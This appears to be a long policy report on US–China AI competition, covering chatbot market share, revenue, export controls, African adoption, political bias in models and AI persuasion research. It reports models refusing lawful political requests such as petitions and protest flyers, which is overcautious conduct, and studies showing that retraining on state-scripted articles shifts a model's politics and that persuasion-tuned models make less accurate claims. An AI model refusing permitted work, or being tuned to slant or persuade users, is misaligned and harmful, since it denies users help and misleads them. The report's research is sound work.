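Ordinary users' choice of AI looked very different from developers' in the most thorough study of chatbot traffic, RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026). The study used website data from 135 countries to estimate that people made 8.2 billion visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, 93% of them to American sites.

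The study also covers the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the nearest thing so far to a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Chinese chatbots' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months and passed 20% in 11 countries, mostly developing ones or ones close to China. Visits to American chatbots kept growing, so many people seem to have tried DeepSeek without giving up what they already used. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 7%.

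These figures are more than a year old and leave out phone apps. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* (2026) counted monthly users instead and still ranked Meta, OpenAI and Google in the top three. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had grown from 230 million users to 345 million since January. World totals include users inside China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, so they are a poor guide to what people use in countries where they can choose freely.

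Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share by country in late 2025. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) lists shares of 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. The Decoder reports that use in Africa was two to four times higher than elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) estimated these figures from its own software's usage data, adjusted for the devices people have in each country, and it sells products that compete with DeepSeek. Still, the pattern makes sense, because DeepSeek did best where American services were restricted or where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with DeepSeek as the default chatbot.

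### Revenue, chips and cloud services

In September 2026, Rhodium Group estimated Anthropic's annualized monthly revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. The combined figure for the six main Chinese developers was about $10.5 billion, according to Exame. Anthropic processed 14.8% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received more than half of the spending.

Chinese developers earn so little partly because they release their models' weights for free, which lets other companies sell access to them. Z.ai began selling access to its GLM-5.3-Flash model on OpenRouter on 26 August and published the weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17% in those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, as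 reported by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Epoch also estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Chinese AI is therefore more widely used than its developers' revenue suggests, and download counts exaggerate how much those developers gain from it.

Chips favour the United States even more. Nolan (2026) noted in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in one quarter, about nine times what the six Chinese developers together earn in a year. Cloud sales are harder to interpret because the big providers report totals that mix AI with ordinary storage and computing. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host its Kimi K3 model for a share of the revenue. If they agree, growing use of K3 would raise American cloud revenue.

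### Kimi K3 and models that are good enough

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In May, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important general benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). (Those benchmarks don't measure cyber capabilities specifically, so Amodei may still have been right.)

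American companies began building on K3 within weeks. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers and whose investors include OpenAI, retrained K3 into a model that it said beat the leading American systems on complicated legal tasks. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had made from Qwen. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can do routine work for as little as a fiftieth of what a frontier model costs. Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

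Spending data from Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, suggests that this movement is still small. Nolan reported that 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI in July paid for platforms offering open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Some of those models are American. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both were rising. But only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic were for Fable 5, its most advanced model. Most customers were buying from American companies but not using their most advanced models, which makes it easier for a cheaper rival to replace those companies later.

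### Chinese models in American research and patents

Some of this use may be hidden. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces where Chinese open-weight models appear, using six kinds of record, including policy documents, lists of model releases, research papers and US patents.

They first asked whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often people copied projects related to language models on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. Three of these decisions were export controls. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among users they classed as American. The first increase is much larger than the second but still small,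 at about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks.

The classification is also rough, because Jin and colleagues treated any copy made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and any later copy as American. GitHub's records normally use Universal Time, in which case the "Chinese" group would include copies made during most of the European and Indian working day and part of the American morning. The result fits their theory that restrictions encourage open models, but the time of a copy is weak evidence of who made it.

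Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of research papers for the names of AI models. They found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies mentioned them too. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA often appeared in US patents and patent applications, but Qwen and DeepSeek almost never did.

Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models in their products but leave them out of patents, because lawyers worry about regulators and about how a Chinese name will look. They warn that patents therefore probably understate the use of Chinese models by a wide margin. They may be right, but they did not observe any company hiding such use. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular only in 2025, so this delay could explain part of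 the gap. Harvey and Thomson Reuters announced their Chinese base models, so at least some companies are willing to disclose them.

### How each government promotes its AI

Washington wants to sell the whole stack together. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package, and the government helps with export licences, financing and diplomacy. Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam, an adviser at the consultancy Africa Practice, described the rules in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in July 2026:

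- A package must cover five layers, from AI hardware up to applications for a particular field such as health care or farming.
- Companies from "countries of concern", which include China, cannot supply any of them.
- The Commerce Department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American.
- Americans must own most of the model's intellectual property, and no country of concern may control it.
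- If the package uses an open-weight model, an American company must adapt, secure and support it.

A health ministry that wanted Qwen on Nvidia chips would have to arrange it some other way. Onyemenam also points out that none of the rules concern the model's quality, which she takes as a sign that Washington doesn't believe quality alone wins customers.

China started earlier. Its Digital Silk Road combines state-backed loans with exports of Chinese networks, data centres and cloud services across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Huawei sells cloud services and AI together in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and North Africa. In much of Africa, people already use Chinese-built networks and cheap phones from companies such as Transsion, so adopting a Chinese chatbot is a small step. The models are free to download, and China also offers AI training to developing countries.

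President Xi Jinping made openness part of China's diplomacy at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by calling on the world to "Encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". China has also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 conference and which is planned to have its headquarters in Shanghai. If Drexel is right that whoever drafts workable rules first has the advantage in negotiations, this organisation could eventually matter more to China than downloads of its models.

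Wang and Siler-Evans found that China holds talks about AI with more countries than the United States does, and starts earlier. They doubt this affects which chatbot people use, though it may help win government contracts and large corporate deals. That seems right, and if so, the two countries' export programmes are competing mainly for the parts of the AI stack that ordinary users never see.

### What African buyers choose

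The makers of Sunflower, a language model for Uganda's many languages, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga (2026) explains why in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Developers could also train them on speech, which helps where many people cannot read.

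Munga concludes that African developers "are choosing what China offers" rather than China itself. They want models that they can afford, obtain and control, and Chinese companies publish more of those. Most of the best American models run only on their makers' servers, where customers pay for each use and can change little. Sunflower is only one case, but it suggests that American companies could win such developers back with better open-weight models, though a Chinese company could win them again a year later.

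Price differences matter less to ordinary users. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most people use the free versions of both. American models used to have an advantage because they supported more languages, but Chinese developers have largely caught up.

Financing, power supply and local regulations can also delay or block foreign technology projects. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned to build a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. According to Onyemenam, the project stalled because Kenya's government hesitated over the long-term financial guarantees and power supply that the companies needed. A better AI model would not have solved either problem. South Africa's local ownership rules have kept out Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, for years.

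The United States has had successes too. Nvidia and Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, have a programme reportedly worth $720 million to install Nvidia's chips in five African countries, starting with 3,000 in South Africa. Cassava already owned data centres and a fibre network running from Cape Town to Cairo, so it did not have to wait for a government to provide them.

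Onyemenam argues that loans, electricity and permits will decide whether Africa adopts American or Chinese AI, because both countries' models are good enough for most purposes there. Munga pays more attention to the models, but the two have different customers in mind. Munga writes mainly about developers choosing a model, and Onyemenam about governments that want data centres. Onyemenam adds that her argument would weaken if the best models pulled far ahead again, for example by doing whole jobs that cheaper ones could not. Access to the best models could then be worth more to a country than avoiding dependence on one supplier.

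### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, foreign customers learned that they could lose access to the most advanced American AI models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let the company restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nolan describes the measure as a brief suspension of foreign access for national security reasons.

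A company in Frankfurt or Nairobi that had just moved its work to Fable 5 would have had to go back to an older model or find another supplier for 19 days. Few companies can have come to depend on the model in three days, so the immediate damage was probably small. The lasting damage is that foreign buyers now know the US government can cut off a leading model almost overnight, even if they have done nothing wrong. A hospital system making a ten-year plan has to take that risk seriously. The Commerce Department gave foreign governments this reason to avoid American AI in the same year that it was encouraging them to rely on it through the American AI Exports Program, whose applications it handles.

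A customer who has downloaded Qwen or Kimi K3 does not face this risk. The Chinese government could block new versions, but it could not take back the copies people already have. Customers who use Chinese chatbots and cloud services do face it, because Beijing could order the providers to cut off foreign customers, just as Washington did.

It is hard to find evidence that many customers left because of the controls. Chinese models had already led on OpenRouter since March. Their share grew to nearly two-thirds in July, but DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable new model in late April, which would explain much of the growth without any loss of trust. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion between July and September, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. None of these figures separates foreign customers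 from American ones. DeepSeek's high shares in Belarus and Cuba suggest that people turn to Chinese AI when American AI is unavailable for years, though both countries are friendly with China and use little AI of any kind.

### Does power come from spreading AI at home?

Both export programmes are based on the idea that a country gains power by supplying other countries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts much more weight on the country's own economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he thinks, like Smith with his example of electricity, that the largest gains go to the countries that use general-purpose technologies most widely. He criticises the common view that a country rises by inventing a new industry first and collecting the profits while it dominates. The gains from widespread use take decades to arrive, and they depend more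 on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use across the economy. In the decades before 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. The United States used machine tools widely, which Smith also cited, and its colleges were training many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japanese companies led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes largely to how widely American businesses adopted computers and how many software engineers American universities trained.

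By this standard, the United States is doing less well than you would expect from its laboratories. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of people worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of the year. The figure was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st, as Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* also noted. The ranking is only a rough guide to who will gain most, because it counts everyone who used an AI product equally, whether a student who asked for one recipe or an engineer who redesigned a factory with it.

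Ding's thesis weakens the case for hurrying. If the gains from AI take decades and depend on training and reorganisation, a country gains little by reaching each new capability six months before its rival. It could even slow the development of frontier models for a while and still grow stronger, as long as its businesses kept learning to use the models they had. The thesis also changes what counts as a loss. An American law firm that cuts its costs with a tool built on Kimi K3 makes the American economy more productive, although on Sacks's measure of market share it has helped China. Whether the model also spreads Chinese political values is a separate question.

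Three cases in 250 years are not many, and the direction of cause is hard to establish because rich countries with good universities adopt new technology more easily. The more serious doubt is whether AI is similar enough to the earlier technologies for the comparison to hold. Unlike electricity, AI could help design better versions of itself. This recursive self-improvement could quickly widen a lead of a few months, and the leading country might gain a decisive military advantage long before people in most offices and factories had learned to use its AI.

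## Do AI systems carry the values of the country that built them?

Chinese and American models give similar answers to general moral questions, and both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Their answers about Chinese politics differ a great deal. So the second claim in the argument for deploying first, that AI carries its makers' values, holds much better for some values than for others.

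### How values get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and picks up views that are common there. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, contain matches to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24% among some of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

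*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also describes an experiment with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little of this material. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. After training on 64,000 articles, the model described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy.

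The developer next trains the model on feedback. People, or another AI, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Whoever writes the instructions for these comparisons decides what counts as helpful or harmful. Anthropic sets out many such decisions in a document it calls a constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which may copy some of the stronger model's outlook along with its skills.

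The company that runs a model can add hidden instructions and filters. Qwen had instructions to "Focus on China's achievements" and avoid negative statements when users asked about China's reputation, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). Filters can block an answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service for programmers returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of answers on some sensitive topics, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025).

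Training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain in every copy of the model, while instructions and filters stay on the operator's servers. A ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own machines avoids the filter but keeps whatever DeepSeek trained into the weights. Some censorship persists in that case, according to Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*.

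### China's rule on "core socialist values"

Chinese law affects all of these steps. The government's interim rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". These values officially include freedom, equality, patriotism and friendliness, and are too broad to give developers much guidance. The article's bans are more specific, covering content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

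*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the state enforces the rules. Companies must register their algorithms, use lawful training data, screen for illegal content, and retrain models to prevent it. Before launch, any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

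The regulator also sends teams to check how models answer politically sensitive questions, and it can fine companies or shut them down. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic content. Nothing in this account suggests that inspectors also check how models answer questions about social issues such as divorce.

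### How Chinese models answer moral questions

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", which people rate from 1 to 5 for how well each describes them. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second had 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, on a scale from 1 to 10.

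Each model answered in English and in Chinese. The researchers told it that it was Chinese or American, or didn't mention a nationality. They ran every combination 20 times and averaged the answers. For comparison, they had moral foundations answers from 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans, and survey answers from 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans.

To measure how closely a model's answers matched a person's, they first adjusted for any general tendency to rate high or low. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of answers, which here runs from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite pattern). For example, if a person rates divorce 8, euthanasia 6 and terrorism 1, and a model rates them 6, 5 and 2, their similarity is almost exactly 1 because the pattern is nearly the same, even though the person uses more of the scale.

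On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral foundations, the maker's country had no detectable effect on the gap in the main analysis. Five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, refused to answer some survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the 0.30 figure covers the other 15 models.

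Language and instructions mattered slightly more than the maker's country. On the survey questions, the AI systems' similarity to respondents rose by an average of 0.042 when the language matched the respondents' country, 0.038 when the instructions assigned a matching nationality, and 0.008 when the maker's country matched.

The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the moral foundations, the models and the Americans both rated statements about care highest. Removing those statements shrank the gap by about a third.

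The moral foundations gap may partly reflect more disagreement among Chinese respondents, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found a substantially larger gap for all 20 models. The survey questions don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence.

Haslett and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because the companies keep their training data secret. One possible explanation is that about half of the text on the web is in English. Another is that standard training methods reward harmlessness, which is close to what the questionnaire calls care. A third is that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, as OpenAI has alleged. All three explanations count against the argument for deploying first. China began blocking ChatGPT in February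 2023, so American companies had almost no market share there, yet Chinese models still showed American moral attitudes. If Haslett and colleagues are right, those attitudes spread through published text, training methods and copied answers, and the large American share of the chatbot market contributed little.

Chinese models can also do well on a more traditional American test. Gloo, a Colorado company, ranked models by how closely they agreed with Christian worldviews, and Qwen and DeepSeek both reached the top six, according to The Star's *China's Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (2025).

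### How Chinese models treat Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from censored social media posts, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

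The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers can't explain most of it. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four models and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but a single early model doesn't prove it.

Developers seem to apply the rules unevenly. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested its 10,030 sensitive prompts on an Alibaba model and got only 13 clear refusals, mostly about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, gave complete answers to only 30% of the questions in a Chinese-language test, down from 52% for its V3 model, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*.

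The US government tests Chinese models through CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives separate rates for English and Chinese. Three months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, but university researchers have found similar patterns.

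Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested two American and two Chinese models with writing tasks instead of direct questions. The tasks, such as writing a letter to a boss or plotting a novel, covered 60 political issues, half concerning China and half the United States. An AI judge, which they had checked against 500 human-labelled answers, rated the results from wholly favourable to wholly critical.

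| Model and test | In English | In Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1: misleading party talking points (CAISI) | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking: party talking points, larger question set (CAISI) | 7% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3: wholly favourable texts on China issues (Lim and Röttger) | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3: same test | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini: same test | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3: same test | 7.0% | 16.7% |

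Asking in Chinese at least doubled each of these rates, including those of the American models. Lim and Röttger found that language shifted the models' stances slightly more than the maker's country did. In English, DeepSeek wrote wholly critical texts about China as often as wholly favourable ones. Most of the foreign customers Washington and Beijing are competing for don't write in Chinese, so they see a milder bias than people in China do.

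English-speaking users still run into some restrictions. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city.

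These models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. Scholars of Chinese censorship have found the same priority among human censors, who leave up a fair amount of criticism but remove posts that might bring crowds together. In Chinese, the models often avoided an open refusal by giving vague or heavily qualified help. Such answers made up 23% of responses in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only refusals will miss many of them.

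By October 2026, most new Chinese models rarely refused political questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked current models hundreds of questions for the testing company Vals AI. He found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while other Chinese models were more likely to endorse the official position. Endorsement is probably worse for users than refusal, because they notice a refusal but may not notice a slanted answer. Chinese models did sometimes criticise the government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and listed the main areas of abuse.

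Other tests have produced very different rates, largely because the testers asked different things. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Five Chinese chatbots were tested on false claims that Beijing promotes, and they failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). None of these rates measures how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda, because most people ask chatbots about other things.

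The bias extends beyond China's own affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key facts and inserted Chinese propaganda in answers about Estonian security. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites two other European assessments with similar findings. Ozerov also found official Chinese terms for Taiwan in the results of routine tasks, including results from OpenAI's newest image model.

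### Why both findings can be true

The moral questionnaires barely cover the subjects that China censors. The World Values Survey includes questions on political systems and security, but it has no Chinese answers to some of them, and Haslett and colleagues left those questions out. A model can therefore match American answers on divorce and corporal punishment and still describe Taiwan as Beijing does. Chinese regulators have strong reasons to control answers about Taiwan and less reason to control answers to moral questions, so developers may never have tried to change the moral attitudes their models learned from the training text.

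Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Haslett and colleagues asked models only for a number. When Ozerov forced models to answer his political questions with yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models' written reasoning more often discussed what answer the test expected. Using Chinese models as coding agents also typically reduced their pro-China lean. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify requests instead of helping with them. The three that completed the whole exercise correctly labelled 95% of the requests for simple criticism as involving no organising, though Chinese models had refused many of those same requests. You therefore can't infer what a model will help with from how it classifies or rates something.

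For the argument about deployment, how models handle political subjects matters more than how they answer questionnaires. American officials worry more about how a Chinese model will answer questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang than about its views on corporal punishment, and the maker's country does influence the answers to those political questions. But a bias on a few subjects is much less than a whole outlook on life, so it supports a weaker version of the claim.

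### What retraining removes

Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen endorsed official positions less often than the original, though the original's lean still sometimes appeared.

CTGT, a San Francisco company that makes customised models, distilled a new model from the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of similar prompts, with only one prompt in each pair about China. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the distilled model described "internment-type facilities". The distilled model had not inherited the censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

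CTGT may have got a cleaner result because a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collects, whereas a retrained Qwen starts from Alibaba's weights. CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish the cause. It also sells distilled models, so it gains if customers stop worrying about this, although it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models.

Retraining can also make an American model more favourable to Beijing. Waight and colleagues did this with only 6,400 articles, and any government could afford to do the same. Many businesses retrain a model to be better at law or finance and never check its politics. Their models would keep some of the original bias, but customers would seldom come across it in a contract review.

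### American models

American models also reflect some of the Chinese government's views. When Waight and colleagues had people compare commercial models' answers about Chinese leaders and institutions, the raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 75% of the time. Osmonbekov reports that in an automated comparison the figure was 88% for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. Across 37 countries, models praised governments more in the local language where the press was less free. An American company with customers in such a country may therefore give them a somewhat flattering picture of their own government without intending to.

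The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested whether ten models, nearly all of them American, would help people criticise governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Researchers in Australia asked the models for protest flyers and critical poems about leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers criticising President Trump and refused all five criticising Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material.

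The sample was small and the Board could not establish the cause. Some refusals mentioned local laws or danger to protesters, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. When the models' answers did include opinions, they were more likely to favour supporting governments that allow free speech. So some American models gave answers sympathetic to democracy but refused to write a flyer against a dictator. These refusals make the models a poor way to spread American values to people living under dictators, who might need those values most.

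American models also differ from one another. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how favourably models described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found differences between regions and languages, but also between American companies, whose models varied in how far they favoured progressive values. Chinese models made for domestic users also differed from those made for users abroad. A country adopting American AI would get a particular company's outlook, which could change with the next version.

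American companies mostly choose these values themselves, and they often aim for neutrality. Anthropic, for example, reported a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness. The federal government began to intervene in July 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that developers should keep out. It is much narrower than China's rule because it covers only the models that federal agencies buy. Still, officials have to decide which views count as dogma, and a later administration could decide differently.

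The order is also in tension with the AI Action Plan, issued the same day, which calls for models "founded on American values". The two are compatible if those values mean free speech and open inquiry, because a model can answer questions about Tiananmen Square or American slavery frankly without taking a party's side. But if officials want models to promote American institutions or foreign policy, those models would not be neutral, and foreign governments would have the same reason to distrust them as Estonia has to distrust DeepSeek.

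## Do people and governments take on the values of the AI they use?

The third claim in the argument for deploying first is that users take on some of an AI's values. This could refer to any of three effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political opinions within fifteen minutes, but most of the change fades over the following months. AI suggestions make people's writing more alike, so a student in Delhi might describe Diwali in American phrases without believing anything new. AI surveillance gives governments more control over their citizens. Cameras that recognise protesters' faces, for example, could keep a government in power without changing anyone's opinions.

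### How far one conversation moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in all. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. After talking to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, participants' average rating was nearly 12 points closer to the side it argued than that of a control group that had no such conversation. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

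The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Using details about the participant added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies, so a government could run a persuasive chatbot without building a frontier model.

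Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including four world debating champions. Elite debaters moved British participants by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI lost this advantage when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

In September 2026 the team asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, more than the 2025 study might suggest. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. A small part of the change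 seems to last, although the two studies used different models and the researchers had not registered their follow-up plan in advance.

People's opinions of well-known politicians change much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model supported rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that rise remained after a month. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, presumably because voters had thought less about it.

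People's basic values, such as their views on free speech or family duty, are probably at least as hard to change as their opinions of Trump. But many people in Kenya or Brazil may have no firm view on Taiwan, and Chinese models give slanted answers on subjects like this. A widely used Chinese chatbot could therefore improve China's reputation abroad without making anyone less attached to democracy. Beijing would gain from that, but the effect is much smaller than the one Senator Coons worried about.

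AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, so a chatbot that changes someone's opinion won't necessarily get them to act on it. In a test by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to donate an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

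### Influence that users don't notice

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. Companies that deploy ordinary assistants usually don't give that instruction, so an assistant's influence would have to come from a slant in how it does everyday tasks. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries in reply to simple questions about historical events can shift people's social and political opinions.

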